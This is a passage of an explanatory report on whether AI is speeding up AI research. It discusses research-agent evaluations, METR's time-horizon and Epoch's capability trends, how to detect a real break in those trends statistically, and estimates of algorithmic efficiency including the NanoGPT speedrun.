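AI reviewers spotted many of the same faults, but the agents responded by adding caveats and narrowing their claims. Both agents finished with more than half of their AI budget unspent. A repeat of one experiment with OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol produced similar research failures, although this agent spent its whole budget in just over two days.

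Two papers are a very small sample. The reviewers knew that an AI had written them, and they may have preferred their own approach. Kirgis and colleagues disclose that some of the core team are known for doubting that runaway self-improvement is imminent. They could not test Anthropic's strongest models, and by November METR was describing even stronger internal models. The result is solid evidence about the limits of two models from mid-2026, but weak evidence about what companies can do with their best systems now.

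### Is judgement the last missing piece?

The shadow evaluations fit a common view that AI has mastered the engineering and lacks only research judgement. Anthropic reported in June that Claude could match or outperform skilled humans at carrying out a well-specified experiment, but that large gaps remained in choosing goals. If this view is right, an improvement in judgement is the sign to watch for.

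Anthropic has tested whether Claude models can choose the next step in a research session better than researchers do. Staff collected 129 moments from real sessions in which a researcher had gone off in an unhelpful direction, showed the models the work up to that point, and asked what to do next. A separate Claude, which could see how the session had turned out, judged whether the model or the researcher had the better idea. Anthropic's best model in November 2025 won 51 per cent of the time, and its best model in April 2026 won 64 per cent.

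The test favours the AI, because it includes only moments when the human could have done better. In 127 other moments, when the researcher's choice was already strong, the models' suggestions won about 20 per cent of the time. If strong and weak choices were equally common, a model with scores of 64 and 20 per cent would beat the researcher about 42 per cent of the time. Anthropic uses the test mainly to compare models with each other, but a sample of 129 gives each score a margin of error of eight or nine percentage points, so the size of the improvement is uncertain.

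Anthropic argues that everyday research is largely a chain of such decisions. But a test of single decisions would miss a weakness of the agents in the shadow evaluations, which often made sensible small decisions, such as adding a check or rerunning an experiment, but never abandoned a failing project to start again.

"Judgement" may also be too broad a label. Kirgis and colleagues disagree among themselves about whether the agents lacked creativity or judgement, or were locked into their first conclusions. The agents also lost track of time and forgot instructions, which better memory might fix without improving their taste. Daniel Kokotajlo of the AI Futures Project says AI may also be limited in learning continually on the job and in learning from little data, though he is unsure that it needs either ability to accelerate research dramatically.

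Judgement could improve quickly. Anthropic compares it to explaining jokes, which AI systems once failed at but later learned to do. AI reviewers might also supply a training signal, since they consistently rejected drafts of the agents' two papers. But both papers were bad, so nobody knows whether the reviewers would have recognised a good one.

Even excellent research judgement, or taste, might not be enough to sustain an acceleration. In the AI Futures Project's model, better coding eventually adds little because experiments need scarce compute, so a self-sustaining acceleration on fixed compute has to come from better taste. Each doubling of AI's effect on research speed comes faster than the one before in 38 per cent of the simulations, but with the median settings each takes 20 per cent longer, so taste alone cannot sustain the acceleration. An AI could therefore replace every researcher,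 and progress would still need a growing supply of chips to keep accelerating.

### Acceleration before full automation

Anthropic also argues that AI can accelerate research even if it lacks good research taste. Most progress in AI is incremental, and Claude already excels at scaling something up, finding what breaks and fixing it. On Anthropic's "conservative reading", humans would keep setting the direction, a single-digit percentage of the work, and the acceleration would still compound.

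If setting the direction of research is 5 per cent of the work and humans still do it at their current pace, research can go at most 20 times as fast, even if AI does the rest instantly. For the acceleration to compound beyond that limit, the human part would have to shrink or speed up. Anthropic already met a milder version of this problem when Claude began producing more code and human code review became a bottleneck.

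The speed-up that METR found at Anthropic is the best evidence that acceleration can start early. The Indian Express reported that human researchers remained in control and that much of the gain came from their use of AI as a research assistant. METR saw some signs that fully autonomous work would soon matter more. In a statement carried by ETV Bharat, Sam McCandlish said METR had concluded that AI cannot yet make the most important contributions to model training on its own.

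Several forecasters had expected a smaller speed-up. In December 2025 the AI Futures Project lowered its estimate of how much AI would speed up research before it could do all the coding. Ryan Greenblatt, an AI safety researcher, had expected a speed-up of 1.15 to 1.3 times this year, according to Mowshowitz. But one of the AI Futures Project's reasons for lowering its estimate still applies. Discoveries get harder to make, so the gains at Anthropic could fade unless AI's contribution keeps growing.

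Full automation may still matter later. OpenAI expects the tasks that are hardest to automate to take up a growing share of researchers' time and become the main bottleneck. ASARA would remove that bottleneck, which is a good reason to treat it as a threshold separate from the start of the acceleration.

The path between the two may be gradual. METR's *A simpler AI timelines model predicts 99% AI R&D automation in ~2032* (2026) does not treat coding and research taste as separate skills. Kokotajlo separates them but expects them to improve together. With his settings, AI has the research taste of a median AI company researcher by the time it speeds up coding about tenfold. A company on that path would be working much faster well before it could do without its best researchers.

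## Trends in task length and capability scores, and how to tell a break from noise

If AI can speed up research long before it replaces researchers, models may start improving faster before any of them passes a test of research ability. Observers mostly look for such an acceleration in two series, METR's time horizon and the Epoch Capabilities Index. Both bent upward in 2024, when AI was doing too little research to explain it, so a bend alone is weak evidence of an intelligence explosion. Confirming a bend also takes a surprisingly long time.

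### How METR computes a time horizon

METR introduced the measure in *Measuring AI Ability to Complete Long Tasks* (2025). It first hires professionals in software, machine learning and cybersecurity, with about five years' experience on average, and times them on tasks that a computer program can mark. It then takes the geometric mean of the times for successful attempts, an average suited to quantities that differ by multiples. The geometric mean of one hour and four hours, for example, is two hours.

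AI agents attempt the same tasks several times each. For each agent, METR fits a curve that relates the probability of success (p) to the time a human needs (t):

log(p / (1 − p)) = α − β log₂ t

Here α reflects the agent's overall ability, and β is how steeply its success rate falls as tasks get longer. The 50 per cent horizon is the task length at which the right-hand side equals zero. Suppose an agent has a 50 per cent horizon of two hours and β is 0.6, an invented value. It should then succeed on 77 per cent of half-hour tasks and 35 per cent of four-hour tasks. Its 80 per cent horizon, the length at which it succeeds four times in five, would be 24 minutes.

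An agent with a two-hour horizon succeeds about half the time on two-hour tasks overall, but its odds vary widely from task to task. METR's *Task-Completion Time Horizons of Frontier AI Models* gives the example of a GPT-5 agent with a horizon of about 2 hours 17 minutes. On tasks that take people between 90 minutes and three hours, it always succeeded on about a third, always failed on another third, and had mixed results on the rest. The horizon is based on how long tasks take people, and agents usually finish several times faster.

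Finally, METR plots the horizons on a logarithmic scale against the models' release dates and fits a straight line, whose slope gives the doubling time. Nguyen and Fithian (2026) point out in *On the estimation and validity of AI time horizons*, a statistical re-analysis of METR's data, that METR estimates the horizons without using release dates, so the method does not assume exponential growth. For models released between early 2019 and March 2025, METR found that an exponential fitted much better than linear growth or a hyperbola, which reaches infinity at a finite date.

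### What changes the doubling time

The original paper found a doubling time of about seven months since 2019, with a possible speed-up in 2024. METR (2026) enlarged its suite from 170 to 228 tasks that January and recalculated the trend over three periods. Brackets show 95 per cent confidence intervals where METR gave them.

| Models released since | Doubling time, old tasks | Doubling time, new tasks |
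|---|---|---|
| 2019 | 196 days (162–223) | 196 days |
| 2023 | 165 days (129–211) | 131 days (107–161) |
| 2024 | 109 days | 89 days |

The periods overlap, so models released since 2024 count in all three rows, and the last row is based on the fewest models. The last column alone therefore doesn't establish that progress is getting faster.

The change from one column to the next is just as important, because the doubling time since 2023 fell by a fifth when METR changed the tasks, the testing software and, to some extent, the set of models. The new suite cut the estimates for two versions of GPT-4 by 35 and 57 per cent and raised GPT-5's by 55 per cent, which made the trend line steeper by lowering its start and raising its end. Estimates for a single model also vary. OpenAI's o3 had a horizon of 94 minutes on the old tasks and 121 on the new ones, while *Measuring AI Ability to Complete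 Long Software Tasks*, the published version of METR's paper, put it at around 110.

In March 2026 METR corrected a mistake in its regularisation, a penalty that keeps a fitted curve from taking extreme shapes. The correction cut horizon estimates for recent models by up to 20 per cent, which is only about a third of a doubling, or little more than a month of progress at a four-month doubling time. If the newest models in a two-year trend lost 20 per cent and the oldest lost nothing, a doubling time of 89 days would lengthen to about 92.

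Later estimates of the doubling time are about four months. The UK AI Security Institute (AISI), a government body that tests advanced models, calculated 4.2 months for METR's 80 per cent horizon, and Anthropic estimated roughly four months. These estimates use different periods, success rates and versions of the data, so they don't show that progress has slowed since January.

Estimates of how long people take to complete the tasks are another source of error. According to Nguyen and Fithian, METR uses an expert's estimate for the 29 per cent of its tasks that have no valid timings. It also leaves out people's failed attempts. ErnestScribbler (2026), in *Robustness check of METR's time horizon trend*, reran the analysis with these uncertainties included. Counting failures raised the horizons by 28 to 47 per cent, and a systematic error as large as the spread between people would shift them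 by a factor of 2.3 in either direction. But the doubling time always changed by less than 10 per cent.

A mistake that makes every task look twice as long raises the whole line by one doubling but doesn't change its slope. Only an error that grows or shrinks with task length can change the slope. For example, METR might have had stronger people attempt the harder tasks, which would make those tasks look too short and lead METR to underestimate the pace of progress. ErnestScribbler could not test for this without more data from METR.

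### Where the tests run out

The January suite had 31 tasks that should take a person at least eight hours, but METR had timed people on only five of them. Once an agent can do most of the suite, a handful of long tasks determine where its success curve crosses 50 per cent. Even for Claude Opus 4.5, with an estimated horizon of 320 minutes, the confidence interval ran from 170 to 729 minutes. When METR added an early version of Claude Mythos Preview in May 2026, it warned that the suite's measurements above 16 hours were unreliable. A real increase from 20 hours to 60 would take about six months at the recent pace, and measurements with the old tasks could miss most of it.

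*AI R&D-relevant model capabilities are improving rapidly* (Kinniment, Shetty and colleagues, 2026), METR's next capability update, came out on 20 November. It adds much longer and more open-ended tasks, according to Newsroom America's *METR's Updated Time Horizon Plot Shows AI Gains Continue on Verifiable Tasks* (2026). Some abilities continued to improve exponentially, but models remained weaker at tasks that require judgement than at coding. When METR asked models to design new AI evaluations, its staff considered none of the results useful. The trend is therefore a much better guide to work that a program can check than to research as a whole.

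AISI separately tracks AI performance on cybersecurity tasks. *How fast is autonomous AI cyber capability advancing?*, from May 2026, reports that the newest results were above the trend since 2024. A few high results could mark the start of an acceleration, but they could also come from a one-off jump or luck.

*Estimating GPT-6 Astra's no-CoT Time Horizon* shows that a model can be clearly ahead of a trend even when its score is too high for the test to measure precisely. The test covers tasks that a model must answer without first writing out its reasoning. Using data up to April 2026, the researchers had predicted that time horizons on such tasks could exceed 7 minutes by 2028 and reach 30 minutes by the end of the decade. GPT-6 Astra, OpenAI's flagship model from September 2026, probably already has a horizon of 15 to 40 minutes. But its score was nearly perfect, so the researchers could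 say only that the horizon is between 8 minutes and an hour. Even 8 minutes would be ahead of the forecast for 2028. This one result doesn't show whether later models will keep improving at a faster rate.

### How the Epoch index works

The Epoch Capabilities Index is less vulnerable to ceilings because it combines many benchmarks, and harder ones can measure progress once models master the old ones. It estimates every model's ability and every benchmark's difficulty together, using item-response theory, the statistical method behind exams in which different pupils answer different questions.

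Suppose model A scores 90 per cent on an old benchmark and 20 per cent on a new one. Model B scores 60 per cent on the new benchmark but was never tested on the old one. A's results show how much harder the new benchmark is, so B can be compared with older models that were tested only on the old one. With enough overlaps like this, every model can be placed on the same scale.

METR's horizon is anchored to the time people need for tasks. Nguyen and Fithian note that the Epoch index has no such outside anchor, which lets it combine many benchmarks but makes the result harder to interpret. The index works somewhat like an IQ score, in that a gain from 130 to 140 need not be the same amount of improvement as a gain from 140 to 150.

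Epoch AI found in *AI capabilities progress has sped up* that the best score had risen about 90 per cent faster since April 2024 than before. The new pace was about 15 points a year, which implies about 8 before. Estimates that run to September 2026 give 14 to 16 points a year, depending on the dates used. On this index, then, progress in the best public models sped up once and has kept a steady pace since.

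Naam's *The Most Important Charts in AI are Wrong* cites a rule of thumb that, among the models METR has tested, about five index points correspond to one doubling of the 80 per cent horizon. A gain of 14 to 16 points a year would therefore double the horizon every 3.8 to 4.3 months, which fits the later readings of METR's series well. The 89-day doubling time would require a gain of more than 20 points a year.

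This agreement is only partly reassuring, because the rule of thumb comes from the same models and both measures rely heavily on tasks with easily checked answers. If developers became much better at training for such tasks, both trends would steepen at once, whether or not other abilities had improved any faster.

### Why two measures of the same models can disagree

METR found a 1.9-fold speed-up at Anthropic on the company's own version of the index, but no such speed-up appeared at the public frontier in 2026. The two results need not conflict. Naam argues that much of Anthropic's visible acceleration came from catching up with its competitors. A company that speeds up from behind doesn't raise the industry's best score until it takes the lead.

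The industry's best score can also start rising faster when no company has accelerated. Suppose company A gains 8 points a year and company B gains 16 but starts 8 points behind. B catches up after one year, and from then on the best score rises by 16 points a year instead of 8. Todd, in *Are the last 3 months the start of an AI acceleration?*, finds a similar effect in revenue. OpenAI's revenue had been growing three- to fourfold a year and Anthropic's tenfold, so their combined growth rate rose as Anthropic's share increased.

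Including unreleased models can also change the conclusion. Mowshowitz notes that the results from Anthropic's public models alone are consistent with a single jump at Claude Mythos and an otherwise unchanged rate of progress. That explanation is much harder to defend once the company's internal models are included. Including them also raised the estimated speed-up from about 1.7, the figure in Anthropic's system card for Claude Haiku 5.5, to 1.9. People outside the company could not see these extra data points until METR reported them.

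How fast task length appears to grow can even depend on the success rate used to measure it. OpenAI reported that its agents completed 23 per cent of internal research tasks of two to four hours in March 2026. By October they completed 35 per cent of tasks twice as long, so at these low success rates the length of task they could manage had more than doubled in seven months. But Naam finds that at 80 per cent success, task length at OpenAI grew far more slowly from June to October than it would have on METR's trend. Agents may sometimes succeed at longer tasks while remaining unreliable on short ones, and a single doubling time would hide this.

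### One line, two lines or a curve

An analyst can look for acceleration by comparing three descriptions of the same data. In the table, y is the index score or the logarithm of the time horizon, t is time, and τ is the date of a break.

| Pattern | Equation |
|---|---|
| One exponential | y = a + bt |
| Two joined lines | y = a + bt before τ; y = a + bt + c(t − τ) after it |
| A line that keeps steepening | y = a + bt + ct², with c above zero |

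The more complicated equations always fit the data at least as well as the simple one, because they reduce to it when c is zero. A better fit alone is therefore not enough reason to prefer them. The analyst can penalise each equation for its extra terms, or fit all three to data from older AI models and see which best predicts the results of newer ones.

A one-off jump in the speed of progress would produce two joined lines, while self-sustaining acceleration would produce a curve. The two can look almost identical over the first few models after a change, so telling them apart requires data from later models.

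A change-point test checks whether the slope changed at a given date. It divides the estimated change by its standard error, the typical error that random scatter would produce. If the slope has not changed, the result will be above 2 or below −2 only about 5 per cent of the time.

That 5 per cent applies only if the analyst chose the date before looking at the data. Someone who tries many dates and reports the most impressive one is more likely to raise a false alarm. Ten independent tries would produce at least one false alarm 40 per cent of the time. Neighbouring dates give similar answers, so the real risk is lower, but a standard version of the test still has to raise its threshold from about two standard errors to about three. The same bias arises when someone notices that models improved quickly in 2024 and then calculates the doubling time "since 2024".

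Checking after every release creates this problem too. A common solution in quality control is a running total called a CUSUM (cumulative sum). After each release, the analyst adds the model's distance above the old trend, subtracts a small allowance, and resets the total to zero if it becomes negative. Random highs and lows mostly cancel out, while a run of strong results raises the total until it crosses a limit and triggers an alarm. A higher limit causes fewer false alarms but takes longer to detect a real break.

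The usual tests also assume that each model is a separate piece of evidence. Models from the same company share data, methods and sometimes much of their training, so if one beats the trend, the next probably will too. According to The Indian Express, the three recent internal models in METR's study of Anthropic finished training between July and October 2026, so they may be closer to one piece of evidence than three. If neighbouring models' deviations from the trend have a correlation of 0.5, about three models provide as much information about the trend as one independent model.

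### How long a real change takes to show

Suppose the doubling time of a measure suddenly falls from seven months to four, while ten models appear each year and their results scatter around the trend with a standard deviation of 0.8 doublings, or a factor of about 1.7. That much noise is plausible. METR's interval for Opus 4.5 implies a measurement error of about half a doubling, and real differences between companies' models add to the scatter.

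The slope rises from 1/7 to 1/4 of a doubling a month, a change of 0.107. If an analyst fits a line to the new models only, the standard error of its slope is approximately:

scatter × √(12 × months between models / (months since the change)³)

Six months after the change, the standard error is 0.21, about twice the size of the change. It falls to 0.073 after a year and to 0.052 after 15 months, when the new slope is about two standard errors above the old one. By then the measured quantity has grown about 13-fold, compared with 4.4-fold if the old trend had continued.

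Even 15 months is optimistic in one respect, because the estimate would reach two standard errors only on average and would fall short of that threshold about half the time. An 80 per cent chance of reaching it would take about 19 months. The next table shows how the 15-month figure changes when one assumption is altered at a time.

| Change to the example | Months until the slopes differ by the required amount | Growth by then |
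|---|---|---|
| None | 15 | 13-fold |
| Half the scatter | 9 | 5-fold |
| Twice as many models | 12 | 8-fold |
| Bar of three standard errors | 19 | 27-fold |
| Neighbouring models correlated at 0.5 | 21 | 38-fold |
| Doubling time falls from four months to three | 17 | 51-fold |

The last row is closest to the present situation, since recent doubling times are already around four months. A further fall to three months would change the slope less than in the original example, so it would take longer to confirm, and the models would be improving faster in the meantime.

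An analyst who knew the old trend line and the date of the change exactly could measure how far new models had risen above that line instead of estimating a new slope from them. In the original example, that would cut the wait to about nine months. In practice nobody knows the date in advance, and having to search for it increases the evidence needed to identify a break.

Sarma and colleagues warn that annual assessments would be too slow if transformative AI arrives in the late 2020s. More frequent testing would help, but the example suggests that better tests would help more. Halving the scatter saves about six months, and doubling the number of models saves about three. But better tests can remove only the scatter that comes from measurement, and some of it comes from real differences in capability between models released at the same time.

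### Acceleration that comes from the scale

Even a statistically solid bend in the trend may come from measuring task length in human time, not from a change in the pace of improvement. Nguyen and Fithian estimated that the difficulty of METR's tasks for AI hardly rises between tasks that take people 2 minutes and those that take 30, but rises fairly steadily with each doubling of human time outside that range. A model therefore needs much less improvement to go from 3-minute tasks to 30-minute tasks than from 30-minute tasks to 5-hour tasks, although both are tenfold increases.

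Suppose models' ability grows by one unit a month. Doubling the time horizon normally takes four units of ability, but only one over an easy stretch of task lengths. The time horizon would then double every four months, then every month while models crossed that stretch, and then every four months again. A chart would show progress speeding up sharply and then slowing down, even though ability had grown steadily.

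Models crossed this stretch at about the time of the apparent break. On the new tasks, GPT-4o, released in May 2024, had a horizon of about five minutes, and Claude 3.7 Sonnet, released in February 2025, had a horizon of 60 minutes. Some of the steep rise in 2024 may therefore reflect METR's choice of tasks. The choice of tasks probably doesn't explain everything, because Claude Opus 4.5 reached 320 minutes in November 2025. That is one doubling every 3.7 months since Claude 3.7 Sonnet, all of it above the easy stretch. Nguyen and Fithian do not dispute the exponential growth.

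Comparing companies can help check for this kind of illusion. If the scale causes a bend, the bend should appear whenever a company's models reach a certain level, so a company a year behind should show it a year later. If a new training method causes it, the leaders and followers should speed up at about the same time, provided the method spreads quickly.

The problem is more fundamental for the Epoch index because it has no natural unit. Stretching the top of the scale would keep every model in the same order but make steady progress look like acceleration. "Twice as fast" on the index means twice as many points a year, which may not amount to twice as much useful ability. According to Infobae, METR warns that Anthropic's version of the index measures tasks that are easy to verify and may exaggerate the real improvement.

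### What caused the 2024 break

AI research automation came too late to explain a break in the spring of 2024, some ten months before Anthropic released its coding agent.

A better candidate is the arrival of reasoning models, which developers train to work through a problem before answering. This training is largely reinforcement learning, in which a model attempts many problems and the training strengthens whatever led to success. OpenAI released its first reasoning model, a preview of o1, in September 2024. That is five months after Epoch's break date, but too few leading models come out each year to date a break to the month. In its original paper, METR attributed longer time horizons mainly to models being more reliable and adapting better to mistakes, along with better logical reasoning and tool use. Training on problems with checkable answers would plausibly improve all of these.

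More compute probably contributed as well. The amount used for reinforcement learning could grow unusually quickly because it started small. If reinforcement learning uses 1 per cent of a company's training compute, a tenfold increase adds only 9 per cent to the total. Another tenfold increase adds more than 80 per cent, and after that, compute for reinforcement learning cannot grow much faster than total training compute. If this explains the faster progress, the speedup should eventually fade.

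The acceleration had not faded on the Epoch index by September 2026. Reinforcement learning may still have had room to grow, or its gains may have shrunk while something else, such as AI-assisted research or growth in spending, sustained the acceleration. In Garicano and Imas's analysis, as Naam reports it, faster growth in spending and other inputs appears to explain much of the acceleration, though how much of it came from AI remains open.

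A speed-up with an ordinary cause can still be relevant to an intelligence explosion. In *Updates from METR report*, Davidson (2026) argues that part of the recent speed-up came from progress becoming easier, for example through reinforcement learning, rather than from companies putting in more research effort. If each unit of effort, whether from people or AI, now produces more capability, the loop of AI improving AI is somewhat stronger than he had thought.

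The cause of the acceleration at Anthropic is also uncertain. METR thinks factors other than AI probably played a large role in late 2025, but it attributes most of the speed-up by October 2026 to AI. Rodriguez explains this change by arguing that a hiring spree, a lot of new data or a research breakthrough could have started the acceleration but could not explain why it lasted. The 2024 break is a reason for caution about this argument, because that faster pace has lasted more than two years even though AI research automation did not start it. Anthropic redacted some of the evidence METR saw, and METR acknowledges that much of this redacted evidence had several plausible interpretations.

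## Measures of algorithmic efficiency

Capability scores rise both when a company finds better methods and when it buys more chips. Measures of algorithmic efficiency are meant to isolate the effect of better methods. Useful research by AI should appear most directly in these measures, because it would reduce the training compute needed for the same result. Algorithmic efficiency is also the quantity in the growth models whose increases lead to further increases. But outsiders have to infer it, and published estimates of its growth range from 1.5-fold to 60-fold a year.

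### From test scores to a yearly saving

Ho, Denain and colleagues (2025), in *A Rosetta Stone for AI Benchmarks*, the paper behind the Epoch Capabilities Index, relate a model's capability (C) to its training compute (F):

C = k ln F + b

Here k is how much extra compute helps, and b is everything else, which they treat as the quality of the algorithms.

The estimate of k comes from Meta's Llama models. Meta trained the models in each family with the same methods and data, so differences within a family come mainly from compute. The average k is 0.168, so ten times the compute adds about 0.39 to a model's score. GPT-4 and GPT-5 are 1.05 apart on the paper's scale.

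They then subtract the contribution of compute from the scores of the leading models. The remainder, b, rose by 0.297 a year. To get the same gain from compute alone, a developer would need e^(0.297/0.168), or about 6, times as much compute. If a model took 6 million chip-hours to train one year, a developer could therefore match it with about 1 million the next.

The plausible range around the estimate of 6 is 1 to 50. Each of the three Llama families has only four models, and k varies from 0.12 to 0.20 across the families. Because k is in the exponent, this difference is enough to move the yearly saving from 4-fold to 20-fold. Ho and colleagues distrust the family that gives the highest figure but found no strong reason to exclude it.

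It is easier to tell whether algorithmic progress has sped up than to tell how fast it is, because k cancels out when we compare two periods. If the yearly rise in b went from 0.3 to 0.6, algorithmic progress would be twice as fast, whatever the value of k. The yearly saving would go from 6-fold to 36-fold, which is still within today's range of uncertainty.

This only works if k stays the same and the compute figures are right. Cunningham and colleagues compare the method to how economists estimate productivity, as the growth left over after accounting for all the inputs. Any mistake about the inputs ends up in the productivity estimate. If a company used twice as much compute as outsiders assumed, its algorithms would look twice as efficient as they are.

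### Why the estimates disagree

Other estimates come from Anson Ho of Epoch AI, Parker Whitfill of METR and Hans Gundlach, each with co-authors, and from the Technical Governance Team at the Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI), a research group concerned with the dangers of advanced AI. In the table, "pretraining" refers to the first and usually largest stage of training, in which a language model learns to predict text.

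| Estimate | What it covers | Yearly fall in compute needed |
|---|---|---|
| Gundlach and co-authors, 2025 | Pretraining, small models | 1.5× |
| Gundlach and co-authors, 2025 | Pretraining, largest models | 2.5× |
| Ho and co-authors, 2024 | Pretraining | 3× |
| Whitfill and co-authors, 2025 | All stages of training | 3.5× |
| Ho and colleagues, 2025 | Benchmark scores of leading models | 6× (1–50×) |
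| Ho, 2026 | All stages of training | 10× |
| MIRI, 2025 | Catching up with an existing capability | 16–60× |

Much of the disagreement is about what to count. Estimates for pretraining leave out the gains from reinforcement learning, and some estimates count better data as an algorithmic gain. *Measuring the dark energy of AI progress*, by a co-author of Gundlach's study, finds that training a small model became about 1.6 times as efficient each year from 2019 to 2026 with the data held fixed. Including better data and better use of it raises the figure to about 2.2.

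Matching an existing model's performance takes less compute than reaching that performance first. A company that wants to match last year's best model already knows that the goal is achievable and roughly how others reached it. It can also train a small model on the answers of a large one, which is called distillation, but the compute used to train the large model is then not counted in the small model's total. Ho and colleagues left distilled models out of their estimate for this reason.

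An apparent jump from 3-fold to 10-fold may reflect only a change of definition. To treat such a jump as a warning sign, an observer needs to apply the same method to successive models.

### Gains that grow with scale

Gundlach and his co-authors ran their own tests of the algorithms instead of relying only on published results. They found that most new methods between 2012 and 2023 saved about the same share of compute in training runs of any size, but a few large changes to model design and scaling practice saved a far larger share in large runs than in small ones, so their yearly figure is higher for the largest models.

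These gains can produce a false alarm. Suppose a method halves the compute needed for a small model but cuts it to a tenth for a model trained with a thousand times as much compute. A company that moves from the small model to the large one will measure a further fivefold gain in efficiency, although nobody has discovered anything new. If companies expand their clusters faster, algorithmic progress will seem to accelerate.

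One way to rule this out is to track training while keeping model size, hardware and data fixed. A public contest has done so since 2024.

### The contest to retrain GPT-2

In the NanoGPT speedrun, entrants compete to train a language model to a set accuracy at predicting text as fast as possible on eight Nvidia H100 chips. The model is the size of the smallest version of GPT-2, OpenAI's language model from 2019. METR (2026) counted 77 records by 36 contributors between May 2024 and March 2026, which cut the training time from 45 minutes to 1.43 minutes.

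Cunningham and colleagues give a much larger figure, a 700-fold fall between 2019 and 2026 in the time needed to reach GPT-2's level. That is about 2.5-fold a year, and it includes faster ways of doing the same calculations, such as arithmetic with fewer digits. Two separate analyses put the gain from needing fewer calculations alone at 1.6- to 1.7-fold a year.

Much of the early progress in the contest came from adopting existing techniques. METR found that techniques taken directly from published papers and software libraries made training 6.7 times as fast, while ideas invented for the contest contributed a factor of 1.6. One entrant got a 30 per cent speed-up by switching to a newly released library. Since January 2025 the gains have come from many small improvements, none larger than 8 per cent, and training has become a little under twice as fast each year.

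The contest has produced methods that are useful elsewhere. Muon, a method for adjusting a model during training, first appeared there and is now used to train large models such as Kimi K2. But other entries exploit quirks of one small model, and the contest's founder says that some are unlikely to work on larger ones. The contest also cannot measure gains that appear only in larger models.

### Whether AI agents set the records

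By April 2026, four of the contest's records credited an AI agent alongside a person. METR judged all four fairly shallow, although recent human entries looked much the same. One agent found that the software had been silently ignoring a setting, a bug people had missed for months. Nobody outside the teams knows how much help the agents had or how many attempts failed.

METR (2026) then ran its own test, published in July. Agents started from a record set in March and worked alone for up to five days, with 32 H100 chips and up to $10,000 each for AI and experiments. GPT-5 and Claude Opus 4.1 appeared to make progress, but the gains disappeared when METR repeated the measurements. GPT-5.5 made training about 1 per cent faster and Opus 4.8 about 1.5 per cent.

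For comparison, two leading contestants told METR how long their records had taken. Their reports suggest that a 1 per cent gain takes about 16 hours of human work, or $2,500. An agent's "expenditure horizon" is METR's term for the budget at which the agent and a person would achieve equal gains. It was $3,300 for Opus 4.8 and $2,300 for GPT-5.5. Above that budget, people were better value because the agents soon ran out of ideas that worked. These figures are sensitive to the estimated cost of human work. If a 1 per cent gain costs a person $1,000, both horizons fall below $200.

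In runs of up to five days, the agents made gains equal to five to eight days of progress at the contest's recent pace, but a second run would probably find many of the same improvements. The contest's maintainer would have accepted only 50 to 60 per cent of the agents' speed-up, and described the changes as "mostly fiddling with knobs". METR estimates that people have put about $250,000 of work into the contest, and concludes that agents working alone have had very little effect on it. METR did not test people working with AI, who might do better than either people or agents alone.

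Newer models may already give different results. *The Decoder's METR introduces a new metric to calculate exactly when AI agents become more expensive than humans* points out that METR left out Claude Fable 5, Claude Opus 5 and GPT-5.6 Sol. The AI company Prime Intellect has tested all three on a separate track of the contest, which counts training steps instead of time. Entrants on this track mainly change the optimiser, the procedure that adjusts a model as it learns.

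Agents have set records in the nanogpt speedrun. *Prime Intellect's Autonomous AI research for nanogpt speedrun* (2026) reports that after two weeks and about 10,000 runs, an agent using Claude Opus 4.7 needed 2,930 steps, compared with 2,990 for the best human entry. When *Prime Intellect's Measuring Autonomous AI Research* later tested 18 models, the human record to beat was 2,600 steps, a claim the contest had not yet formally accepted.

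In that experiment the agents had no internet access and started from an old baseline of 3,290 steps. The best, Fable 5, reached 2,726 steps in just under nine days, closing 82 per cent of the gap to the human record. Some models ran for much longer than others, so comparing all of them after one day is fairer. By then Fable 5 had closed 41 per cent of the gap, Opus 4.8 16 per cent and GPT-5.5 8 per cent.

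Prime Intellect found that most models came up with similar ideas, and that the best ones stood out by testing them more carefully and returning to ideas that had failed earlier. None invented a fundamentally new method. The agents may have learned the winning techniques from research papers in their training data, which would make rediscovering them easier than extending the record. Still, this is a large change from 2025, when *The Automated LLM Speedrunning Benchmark* found that leading models struggled to reproduce known improvements even with detailed hints.

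### AI discoveries beside the yearly trend

Companies have also used AI to improve the training of their own models. Google DeepMind reported in May 2025 that AlphaEvolve, a system that repeatedly rewrites and tests code, had made an important piece of the software for its Gemini models 23 per cent faster. This cut Gemini's total training time by 1 per cent.

If efficiency triples every year, a 1 per cent saving is equivalent to about three days of normal progress, and about 110 such savings, compounded, equal a year's progress. A single discovery of this size is therefore no sign of acceleration, but a system that found two or three every week would match the whole trend.

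METR mentions several later examples, including TTT-Discover, which also sped up code for AI chips, and "autoresearch", which sped up the training of nanochat, a small language model. It cautions that developers mostly report their successes, and that outsiders cannot easily compare these gains with what people would have achieved with the same effort.

The usual estimates may leave out gains from faster code. AlphaEvolve's improvement let chips do the same calculations in less time, so a measure that counts calculations would show no gain. In the GPT-2 contest, gains of this kind contributed only about 10 per cent between 2024 and 2026, perhaps because the starting code was already highly optimised.

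### What would count as a break caused by AI

A single new method can look like a lasting acceleration in efficiency gains. Suppose efficiency normally triples each year, and one year a new method also halves the compute needed, making that year's gain sixfold. If the gain returns to threefold the next year, the method brought progress forward by about seven and a half months but did not change its pace. To be evidence of automated research, faster gains would have to last through several generations of models, with new improvements continuing to arrive.

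The improvements should also come from several parts of model-building. Cunningham and colleagues expect AI to help most where results are cheap to check, such as making models run faster, and less with new model designs, which may need expensive training runs to test. A burst of progress confined to faster code would fit this expectation, but it could end once the code was nearly as fast as it could be. Simultaneous gains in model design, data and training methods would be much stronger evidence that AI had sped up research in general.

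Growth in staff and experiments must also be too small to explain the change. Cunningham and colleagues estimate that efficiency has grown about as fast as research effort. If a company's staff and experimental compute began to grow fivefold a year, efficiency would therefore eventually improve fivefold a year too, even with no contribution from AI. That growth would not fully explain a tenfold annual improvement.

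Companies could make this comparison fairly easily. *Measuring AI R&D Automation* (Chan, Padarath and colleagues, 2026) suggests that companies share any sensitive figures with auditors or governments in confidence. Outsiders can estimate staff numbers and compute use from public sources, though less accurately.

Efficiency is harder for outsiders to track. Companies keep their best methods secret, and little information is available about the compute used for models released since 2024. An outsider who underestimated the compute for one important model by half would calculate the same sixfold gain for the year as in the example above. Only a few leading models come out each year, so one mistake can distort the whole trend.

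More sensitive statistical tests cannot remove these problems. Ho and colleagues simulated a doubling in the speed of capability growth and could usually detect it within two or three months. But when they simulated steady progress, the same method raised a false alarm 38 per cent of the time.

Outsiders also get the evidence late. A researcher may see a method work in small experiments months before the company uses it in a major training run, and outsiders can measure the result only after the company releases the model. METR points out that some pretraining methods cannot be judged accurately until a company has spent millions of dollars on a large run. The earliest evidence of a break in the trend is therefore likely to be a series of small internal experiments in which the same result takes less and less compute.

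### What falling prices add

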